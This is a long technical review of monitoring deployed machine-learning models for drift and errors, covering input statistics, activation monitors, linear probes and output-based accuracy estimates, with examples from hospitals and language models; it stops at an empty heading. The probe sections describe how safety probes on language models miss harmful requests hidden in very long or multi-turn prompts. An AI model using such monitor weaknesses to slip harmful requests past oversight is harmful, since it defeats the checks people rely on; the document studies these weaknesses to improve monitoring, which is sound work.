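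In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether larger input drift goes with larger errors. They ran two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three datasets from 1,248 traffic sensors, without retraining the models. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hour with quieter times, and one group of sensors with the rest. They measured each change with the Wasserstein distance, the KS statistic and the difference in means. In seven of the nine comparisons, the forecast error stayed the same or fell, by as much as 54.7%. In one dataset, the change to weekends had the smallest distance of the three changes but raised the error by up to 29%.

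The models' design explains much of this. Both subtract the recent average from the data before forecasting and add it back afterward. If traffic rises by 100 vehicles throughout, the Wasserstein distance is 100, but the forecast also rises by 100 and the error doesn't change. Some of the improvement may also come from lighter traffic, since absolute errors tend to shrink when there are fewer vehicles. The researchers chose the nine comparisons, so seven in nine doesn't estimate how often drift is harmless in general. They also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and error across different datasets. The distance may therefore be more useful for comparing datasets than for ranking changes within one deployment.

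*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* found a similar result on chest X-rays. It applied 30 controlled changes, such as blur and noise, and used the size of the pixel change to predict how much worse the models' probabilities would get. For its two main models, these predictions did not reliably beat simple guesses based on the average harm of other changes or on whether the change was mild, medium or strong.

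In some hospital records, drift did accompany a loss of performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied 239,246 admissions to a US hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every year. The inputs fell into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, and the models generally did better within a period than across the two. The periods found in the data matched those found in performance, and the match was statistically significant for nearly every measure. But this result rests on twelve years of data and essentially one event, and the admission dates could be off by a year. The relation between some codes and death also changed, so the change in inputs may not account for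 the whole loss.

*From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss their MRI appointments. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 on the validation data to 0.61 over a 13-month live test of 5,882 appointments. The paper attributes part of the fall to drift in the types of appointment and the reasons for them. The label "None Given", part of the model's most predictive feature, fell from about 13–15% of appointments in 2015–2019 to 5–6% in a later phase of the study.

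Whether drift counts as harmful also depends on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 in 2016–2017 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, so it ranked patients slightly better than before. Yet its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 comes from the years used to build the model, so it understates the error to expect on new patients, but a hospital that relied on the predicted bed count would still have had a problem that the AUROC did not show.

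### Failures that barely change the inputs

Input monitors also miss harmful changes. As the toy classifier showed, serving faults downstream of the input log and concept drift can both leave the recorded inputs unchanged.

A change in a small group of patients is also hard to detect, because it barely moves the KS statistic. If the group makes up 2% of all patients, the statistic can't move by more than 0.02, even if every patient in the group changes completely. The hospital would need about 9,250 cases in each window for a shift of that size to reach the 5% limit.

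Yet the damage within a group can be large. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test for heart failure, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The study's monitor, which compared a classifier's outputs rather than the raw inputs, detected this shift. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

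A hospital can test important groups separately, but the samples are much smaller. In a window of 500 patients, a group that makes up 2% of patients has ten members. With ten cases in each window, the KS statistic has to exceed about 0.6 before the test raises an alarm, so the hospital would have to collect data for much longer to detect a less extreme change.

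## Watching the model's internal activations

An input monitor reacts to every change in the X-rays, including those that don't affect the classifier. Activations show what the classifier did with each image, so a monitor based on them can filter out much of the harmless drift.

Activations have three uses that are easy to confuse. A hospital can compare the activations from two windows to check whether its cases as a group have changed. It can also measure how far a single case's activations lie from familiar ones, and warn the radiologist about that image. Or a developer can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the activations to detect one specific property, such as whether a chatbot user is asking for help with a crime.

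An outside encoder's vector describes the image, not how the classifier processed it. If an update corrupts the images sent to the classifier but not those sent to the encoder, the classifier's activations change and the encoder's vectors don't. A new kind of shadow that the classifier doesn't respond to can change the encoder's vectors without changing the activations.

### Layers and pooling

Storing every activation is rarely practical. One layer of an image classifier might produce 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in the image, or about 100,000 per X-ray. *Pooling* summarizes each of the 2,048 numbers across all positions, usually by averaging, but loses the location of whatever caused them.

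A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. Other researchers use only the vectors of the last token or the last few.

The choice of layer matters too, because early layers are close to the raw input and late ones to the output. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried every layer on labelled prompts and kept the one that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts Tsatsos held back for testing. A monitor that only compares windows has no labels for choosing a layer, so recording several is safer. In the toy classifier, for example, swapping two features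 changed both activations but not their sum in the next step.

### Comparing two windows

The tests for inputs also work on pooled activations. A hospital can calculate the maximum mean discrepancy between old and new activation vectors, or train a classifier to tell them apart. It should treat the results with the same caution, because a change in activations can be harmless. If more patients have enlarged hearts, the activations linked to heart size will change even if the model is right as often as before.

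Some models have no layers, including *tree ensembles*, a common choice for patient records. A tree ensemble adds up the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions. For such models, Mougan Navarro monitors feature attributions, mainly *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over every order in which the features could be added.

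For example, a model might predict a 30% risk that a patient will return to hospital, when the average is 10%. It would predict 16% from the patient's age alone and 20% from a blood test alone. If we add age first, age contributes 6 points and the blood test 14. If we add the blood test first, each contributes 10. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for age and 12 for the blood test, which add up to the 20-point difference from the average.

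The monitor calculates these contributions for every case in both windows and trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as an input monitor can do with the features themselves. A feature that the model doesn't use should contribute nothing, so drift in it should not cause an alarm. However, this depends on how the method calculates the prediction "without" a feature. If it replaces the missing value with values typical of similar patients, an unused feature can be assigned a contribution because it is correlated with a used one. Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute for most models, since 20 features have about a million subsets, but faster methods exist for tree ensembles.

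### Scoring a single case

To judge one case, a monitor needs a distance that allows for the way activations normally vary. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this. For each class c, μ_c is the average activation vector of the reference cases in that class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies within a class and how each pair varies together. The squared distance to the nearest class is:

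M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A layer might have two activations that average (0, 0) for normal hearts and (4, 4) for enlarged ones. Within each class, each activation has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a case's activations differ from a class's averages by a and b, its squared distance from that class is (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

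An X-ray at (1, 1) is 1.1 from the normal class and 10 from the enlarged class, so its score is 1.1. An X-ray at (1, −1) is 10 from normal and about 28 from enlarged, so its score is 10. On a plot, the two points are equally far from the normal class's average, but the second breaks the usual pattern. If the activations follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of X-rays of normal hearts would score 10 or higher.

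Estimating Σ for a real layer takes much more data. With 2,048 activations, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the monitor can't invert it if there are fewer reference cases than activations. The usual remedies are to simplify Σ or to reduce the activations to fewer numbers first.

A simpler approach is to store which activations occurred in training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each activation to on or off. They run the training data through the trained network and store the resulting patterns, such as 1101. After deployment, the monitor counts the positions where a new pattern differs from the nearest stored one (the *Hamming distance*) and warns if the count exceeds a limit. After the researchers adjusted the limit, the warnings covered a significant portion of the misclassified test cases, with few false alarms.

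Finer levels would keep more information, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the Hamming distance would then no longer reflect how far apart the levels are. If two bits encode four levels, the neighboring levels 1 (01) and 2 (10) differ in both bits, while levels 0 (00) and 2 (10), which are farther apart, differ in only one.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes other monitors, which store the smallest and largest training value of each activation and warn when a new value falls outside that range. This check is quick but ignores how activations combine, so it would miss the X-ray at (1, −1), which is well inside both ranges. An on/off monitor would miss it too, because about one normal heart in five has one activation above zero and the other below. Ranges can also only widen as training cases are added, so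 a single odd case can make the monitor less sensitive.

### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

These scores measure how unusual a case is, but the hospital wants to know whether the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays come from a new machine, and the classifier misdiagnoses 5 of them and 95 of the 950 familiar ones. A monitor that flagged exactly the X-rays from the new machine would give 50 warnings, 45 of them about correct diagnoses, and would miss 95 of the 100 errors.

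Much of the research on monitors tests how well they detect inputs from another dataset. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) objects to this because, in its experiments, the best monitor for that task was not always the best at detecting the model's errors. It also argues that researchers have no clear definition of "out of distribution", which makes their results hard to compare. It proposes testing monitors on errors directly, which is possible for most existing methods without modification. It also recommends removing the training cases that the model gets wrong before fitting the monitor, because otherwise the activations behind those errors count as familiar. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) instead keeps those cases and records the activation patterns of both correct and incorrect answers, so a familiar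 pattern can also trigger a warning.

I would not conclude from this that unfamiliarity is useless.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar activations and errors overlap considerably. A correct answer on an unfamiliar image may also be luck, because nobody has measured the classifier's error rate on such images, and a radiologist may reasonably want to know that.

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) tries to detect errors directly, from how activations change between layers. The monitored model is ResNet-50, an image classifier that is 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At each of five points in the network, the monitor turns the activations into 112 numbers: 64 from a Fourier transform, which measures how rapidly the values fluctuate; 32 from wavelets, which measure fluctuations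 at several scales; and 16 from simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent network then processes the five sets of numbers in sequence, both forwards and backwards, and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

The monitor trains in three stages of increasing difficulty. It learns first from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, then from rotated, shifted and noisy images, and then from images that Arunan altered to cause errors. It then trains on a mixture of all three.

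Arunan trained the monitor from three random starting points and tested it on ordinary mistakes. The AUROCs were 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one run did no better than guessing. Methods based on the model's outputs, such as its confidence, scored between 0.50 and 0.56. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.33, worse than guessing, because wrong answers tended to lie closer to familiar activations than right ones did.

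These results are weak evidence for the method. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so a score near 0.50 for the confidence baseline suggests a problem with the comparison. The mistakes used to train and test the monitor both came from the validation set, and Arunan does not describe keeping them separate. The Fourier features may not help, since removing them raised the AUROC of one run from 0.91 to 0.96. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, the monitor scored only 0.52.

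### Reading one property with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the pooled activation vector z by a weight, adds an offset b, and converts the total into a probability:

s = w · z + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With z = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, s is 1.5 and p is 0.82. Developers run labelled prompts through the model and choose the w and b that best predict the labels. The probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed z.

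A linear probe can't represent a property that depends on an interaction between activations, such as two that matter only when both are high. Oldfield and colleagues add products of activations to the probe's formula. On some models, this improved accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompts. The monitor can save computing time by calculating the products only when the result from the linear part is uncertain.

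A probe may also detect something other than the property its developers intended. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. For example, a safe request may ask how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a program. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a text-only classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts from that source that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

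### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes for its Gemini models. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that also contained large amounts of computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

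A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of the short harmful requests and 99% of the long ones. In a long prompt, the other tokens outweigh the harmful ones in the average. If each token of a harmful request scores +3 and every other token scores −1, a prompt with 50 of each averages +1. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear with 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, did little better, missing 10% of the short requests and 88% of the long ones.

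Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average prevents this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score high. One probe of this kind missed none of the long harmful requests but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that averages scores over each run of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long harmful requests and 9% of the short ones, and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

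An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed only 1.3% of the long requests, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

The chosen probe still missed 26% of the requests that became harmful over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate checker, missed 14%.

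False alarms matter a lot because harmful requests are rare. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request.

They also tested a combination in which Gemini 2.5 Flash checks only the prompts that the probe is unsure about. Sending Flash 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

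### When the system around the probe changes

A probe can give different results for the same prompt because of rounding. Servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect of batch size and number format on three language models, using probes for spam and film-review sentiment.

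When the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts differed between the two setups. When they used the 20th token of the reply, 2.8% differed. Rounding sometimes makes the model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the reply. Where the two replies matched at the tokens Khatri checked, 0.15% of verdicts differed, compared with 12.9% where they did not. Accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because the verdicts that became wrong were largely offset by others that became right.

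An engineer who tests for serving faults by rerunning a stored prompt should therefore allow for small differences in the activations, and should compare them at the end of the prompt, before the replies can diverge. Engineers should be more cautious with monitors that look up a case's nearest neighbors. In one 16-bit format, the sets of ten neighbors found before and after a change in batch size overlapped by only 95%, even at the prompt. In another 16-bit format, 80% of one model's stored results were not valid numbers. Khatri used small batches and fairly easy tasks, so the effects in a real service could be larger.

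Changing the model itself does more damage to probes' performance. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, updated the models, and applied the old probes in 2,520 tests. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information and in 8% of tests for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

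The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, since probes that Duan retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

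Tsatsos found much less damage. The study applied probes from four base models, without changes, to eight successors: four chat models and four models trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Changes in the activations at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its score.

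The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's probe for requests a model should refuse also used XSTest, and it was the most stable of the four. How long a probe lasts may therefore depend heavily on the property it detects and the prompts used.

Thresholds carried over less well than rankings. On the four models trained to imitate reasoning, the old probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from the other source.

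*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) transfers probes between unrelated models. It describes each case by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, which makes the numbers comparable even when the models differ in size. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. But a probe that predicts whether a solution to a math problem will be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.78 for one trained on that model. A developer could not have detected this failure without labels from the new model.

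### What activations miss

Every update to the classifier can invalidate the hospital's reference activations, including the class averages, covariances, stored patterns and ranges. To rebuild them, the hospital has to run its reference X-rays through the new version, so it must have kept the images.

A hospital that receives only scores from its vendor can't do any of this. The vendor could calculate a distance inside the product and return it with each score, but the hospital couldn't check it independently. The method of Bakker and Louizos lets someone develop a probe on an open model, but running the probe still requires activations from the vendor's model.

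Access to a model's activations doesn't help when a new kind of input produces familiar ones. A classifier trained only to judge heart size doesn't need to preserve details of the lungs. An X-ray that shows a new lung disease may therefore produce the same activations as a healthy patient's, in which case its Mahalanobis distance will be small. A separate encoder trained on a wider range of images might detect the difference.

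Probes miss even more, because each one measures a single direction. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers does not detect any change at right angles to its weights, and a probe for cyberattacks is not designed to detect wrong medical advice. Developers can add probes for other properties, including character traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users), but they must first name each property and collect labelled examples of it.

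## Watching the outputs

Even a hospital that never sees its classifier's activations gets a score for every image, and it can compare these scores between windows.

### Counting flags and comparing scores

The simplest output monitor counts how often the model predicts each class. Suppose the chest X-ray classifier normally flags 10% of images for an enlarged heart. With 500 images in each window, chance alone changes that share by more than about 4 percentage points only one time in twenty, so a window in which the classifier flags 16% is worth investigating.

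Counting flags misses many changes, because a score affects the count only when it crosses the threshold. Suppose a software update lowers every score by 0.05. If 1% of images used to score between 0.50 and 0.55, the share of flags falls from 10% to 9%, or from 50 images to 45, which would probably go unnoticed. But most of the images show normal hearts, and their scores bunch near zero. If 30% of all images used to score between 0.05 and 0.10, they now score below 0.05, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic comparing scores before and after the update is at least 0.30, well above its 5% significance limit of 0.086 for windows of this size.

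The KS statistic for the scores is the largest gap between the two distributions, so it is at least as large as the change in the share of flags, which is the gap at the threshold of 0.5. However, chance gaps can occur at any score, so the KS test needs a higher limit than a test on the flags alone (8.6 percentage points against about 3.7). If a change affects only scores close to the threshold, counting flags can detect it sooner.

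### An early comparison of monitors

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared monitors on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise to the test images, rotated and shifted them, made tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, or removed images of one class. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then tested whether each monitor could tell the altered images from the originals at a 5% significance level. The table shows the share of changes that four monitors detected.

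| New images | Pixels | Classifier trained to tell old from new | Predicted classes | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 36% | 21% | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% | 46% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 67% | 57% | 79% |

Each image has ten class probabilities. The monitor ran a KS test on each class's probabilities and used a stricter threshold to allow for the ten tests. With 100 images, it detected about twice as many changes as a monitor that recorded only the predicted class.

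Part of the advantage over pixels comes from running fewer tests. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so each pixel's p-value has to fall below about 0.00006, while the p-value for each class probability only has to fall below 0.005. But fewer tests can't explain the whole advantage. Rabanser and colleagues also compressed the images to 32 numbers with methods that ignore the classes, and monitors that applied the same kind of test to those numbers detected at most 38% of changes with 100 images. The classifier has learned to keep the features that separate the classes, and many of the simulated changes probably disturbed those features.

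The type of test also mattered. With 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 35% of changes when they applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the same class probabilities, compared with 47% when they used a different test.

Monitoring class probabilities worked poorly for some changes. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of tests with 10,000 images. It detected the removal of images of one class, a prevalence shift, in 7% of tests with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. In the mildest version, the class's share fell only from about 10% to 9%, a change that small samples would be expected to miss.

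Some of the changes the monitors detected were harmless. In one test, the classifier had learned 100 objects from photographs taken from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new photographs showed them from the other side. The monitor detected the difference, but the classifier did as well as before. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, because the sixes are drawn slightly differently in the two sets.

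### One reference or many

A company that supplies the same model to several hospitals has to decide whether to pool the hospitals' scores. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice with a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumor. They treated four data sources as four hospitals, replaced some of the predictions with random values, and ran KS tests on the results.

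A single monitor for the pooled scores detected 55% of the batches with drift, because a change at one site can be hidden by scores from the others. Separate monitors that compared each site with its own past detected 86% and raised false alarms on 14% of the unchanged batches. Monitors that compared each site with the average of all sites detected 90% but raised false alarms on 35%, because a hospital with unusual patients differs from the average even when nothing is wrong.

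A new hospital has no past scores, so Rafael-Palou and colleagues start with the shared reference and gradually mix in the site's own scores, but only while the monitor detects no drift. This scheme detected 82% of the drifted batches and raised false alarms on 21% of the others. A decline too slow to trigger an alarm could still become part of the reference. The study was small, with 300 test cases in total and only 11 reference cases at one site, and the results varied widely between simulations. The researchers added the drift directly to the predictions, so the study can't show how often alarms would coincide with worse diagnoses.

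### What a higher flag rate could mean

When the share of flags changes, the hospital wants to know why. If it assumes that only the disease's prevalence has changed, it can calculate the new prevalence.

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged. If a fraction π of patients are sick, the share of flags q is:

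q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for π gives:

π = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and 10% of patients have pneumonia. It flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27% of images. If the flagged share rises to 41%, the estimated prevalence is (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 30%.

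With more than two classes, the *confusion matrix* C replaces sensitivity and specificity. Each column of C lists how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of one true class. The lists of predicted and true shares, q and π, are related by q = Cπ, so the hospital can recover the true shares as π = C⁻¹q, but only if C has an inverse. With two classes, C has an inverse unless sensitivity + specificity = 1. In that case the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often, so its flag rate doesn't depend on prevalence. Rabanser and colleagues built on an earlier result by Lipton, Wang and Smola, which uses the same condition to show that a prevalence shift must change the distribution of predictions.

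The correction is valid only if the patients within each class look the same as before. If prevalence instead stays at 10% and sensitivity at 0.9, a drop in specificity to about 64% also raises the flag rate to 41%, since 0.09 + 0.356 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41.

| | Before | More pneumonia | More false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Images flagged | 27% | 41% | 41% |
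| Flagged patients who have pneumonia | 33% | 66% | 22% |
| Patients whom the classifier gets wrong | 19% | 17% | 33% |

In the first reading, a flag is twice as likely to be right as before. In the second, it is a third less likely to be right, and the overall error rate has risen by 14 percentage points.

The full distribution of scores can sometimes rule out a pure prevalence shift. In such a shift, the proportions of sick and healthy patients change but the distribution of scores within each group doesn't, so every threshold must give the same estimate of prevalence. If a threshold of 0.5 gives 30% and a threshold of 0.8 gives 16%, something else has changed. But agreement between thresholds doesn't prove that only prevalence has changed. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and another 20% have a new lung disease that produces exactly the same distribution of scores. Every threshold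 would then give an estimate of 30% for pneumonia.

Small errors in specificity also greatly distort the correction when a disease is rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, so it raised an alert in about 14% of stays. If that share rose to 15%, the formula would give a sepsis rate of 5.2%, an increase of nearly 60%. But a drop in specificity of about one percentage point would cause the same rise in alerts.

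### Sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

Hospitals faced this ambiguity in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. They counted at most one alert per patient per day in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

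Three weeks before that date, the hospitals had 10,159 patients, and the model raised 953 alerts a day, for 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, for 21% of patients.

A monitor that counted only alerts would have detected the change late. One week after the first case, there were 911 alerts a day, about the same as before, but the number of patients had already fallen, and the share of patients with alerts had risen from 9% to 11%. The alert count did not clearly rise until the following week, when it reached 1,042 a day.

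The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The decision followed nurses' reports of too many alerts. Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts and confirmed that they had increased at the time of the complaints.

Wong and colleagues did not evaluate whether the alerts had become less accurate. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain some of the higher share, but the loss of healthier patients can't explain all of it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would come to only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day had to come from new patients or from patients whose scores had risen.

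A pure prevalence shift is also implausible. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model found a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. With a sensitivity of 33%, the denominator in the prevalence formula is at most 0.33, so a 12-point rise in the alert rate would require the share of patients with sepsis to rise by at least 36 points. This is only a rough check, because the two studies may count alerts differently, but it suggests that the patients within each class had changed too. COVID-19 could have had that effect, because it made many people severely ill in ways that were absent from the model's training data.

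The hospital could act without settling the question, because nurses have limited time and even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so it might not suit COVID-19 patients. If a hospital limits the number of alerts per nurse, an output monitor can check that limit directly, without diagnoses.

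### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the model's *confidence*. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. For a calibrated model, the average confidence on new cases estimates its accuracy on them.

Neural networks are often badly calibrated. Developers can correct this on the reference data with *temperature scaling*, which makes the model more or less confident overall by dividing the scores it converts into probabilities by a constant. But the correction may no longer hold after the data change. A common remedy is to estimate accuracy by adding the change in average confidence to the accuracy in the reference window. If accuracy in that window was 90% and average confidence has since fallen by 5 points,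 the estimate is 85%.

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method works for every shift, propose a different estimator, *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose the classifier got 100 of 1,000 reference images wrong. The hospital finds the confidence value that exactly 100 of the reference images fall below, say 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 18%. This estimate is correct if the classifier got 180 of the new images wrong, even if they aren't the same 180 that fell below 0.62.

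On CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points using average confidence, 11.1 using the change in confidence, and 3.9 using the threshold method. On new versions of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the errors were 6.0, 5.8 and 0.8 points. These figures are for calibrated models and a version of the threshold method that uses the probabilities of all classes. An average error of 4 points is small for research purposes but would be too large for a hospital that wants to catch a 5-point fall in accuracy.

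The estimates were much worse when the classes contained new kinds of object, such as when a model trained to recognize dogs from some breeds is tested on others. On four datasets of this type, the thresholded estimate's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. Garg and colleagues also adjusted the change-in-confidence method using labelled examples of other shifts. This reduced its error on one of the datasets from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the thresholded estimate had an error of 10.2 points without using any such examples.

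All of these methods rely on a model becoming less confident when it makes more mistakes. Suppose an update turns every X-ray black, and the classifier labels each one "no pneumonia" with 97% confidence. No image's confidence falls below 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 100%, although the classifier now misses every patient with pneumonia. Less extreme shifts can also make the estimate too high. Garg and colleagues construct an example with two features in which the estimate stays exact as a misleading correlation weakens, but is too high once the clearest cases disappear.

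### Comparing the model with its alternatives

Garg and colleagues also tested a method that trains the same network twice, with different random choices, and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which the two versions disagree. Its estimate was off by 6.6 points on the damaged CIFAR-10 images, which was better than average confidence, but by 17.9 points on a set of Amazon reviews. Two networks trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes, and this method doesn't count those.

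A more demanding test looks for an alternative model that does as well as the deployed model on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. Where the two disagree, we can't tell from the old data which is right. Detectron, a method by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, trains such alternatives after deployment. This takes a lot of computing and requires the hospital to keep the training data, which may contain private records.

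D3M, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, avoids both requirements. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer gives the network a special last layer. For each input, this layer produces a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores for each class, instead of a single score. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes m unlabelled inputs from the reference data, draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers from the last layer, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which rates are normal.
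3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same number for m new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is as high as the top 10% of the normal values, or whatever share of false alarms the hospital accepts.

In symbols, ȳᵢ is the deployed model's answer for input i, and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in the k-th set:

φ = max over k of (number of inputs where ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m

If the highest disagreement on 50 inputs normally exceeds 12 only one time in ten, a new batch of 50 that reaches 17 would trigger an alarm.

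Like the confidence methods, D3M depends mainly on the model's confidence. It samples an answer for each input separately, using the model's own probabilities. If the model is 90% confident in its answer for an image, the sampled answer will differ from it 10% of the time. (This is exact at the sampling setting used for three of the four datasets.) Disagreement therefore rises mainly when average confidence falls, so D3M can also miss a model that is confidently wrong.

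### What D3M guarantees

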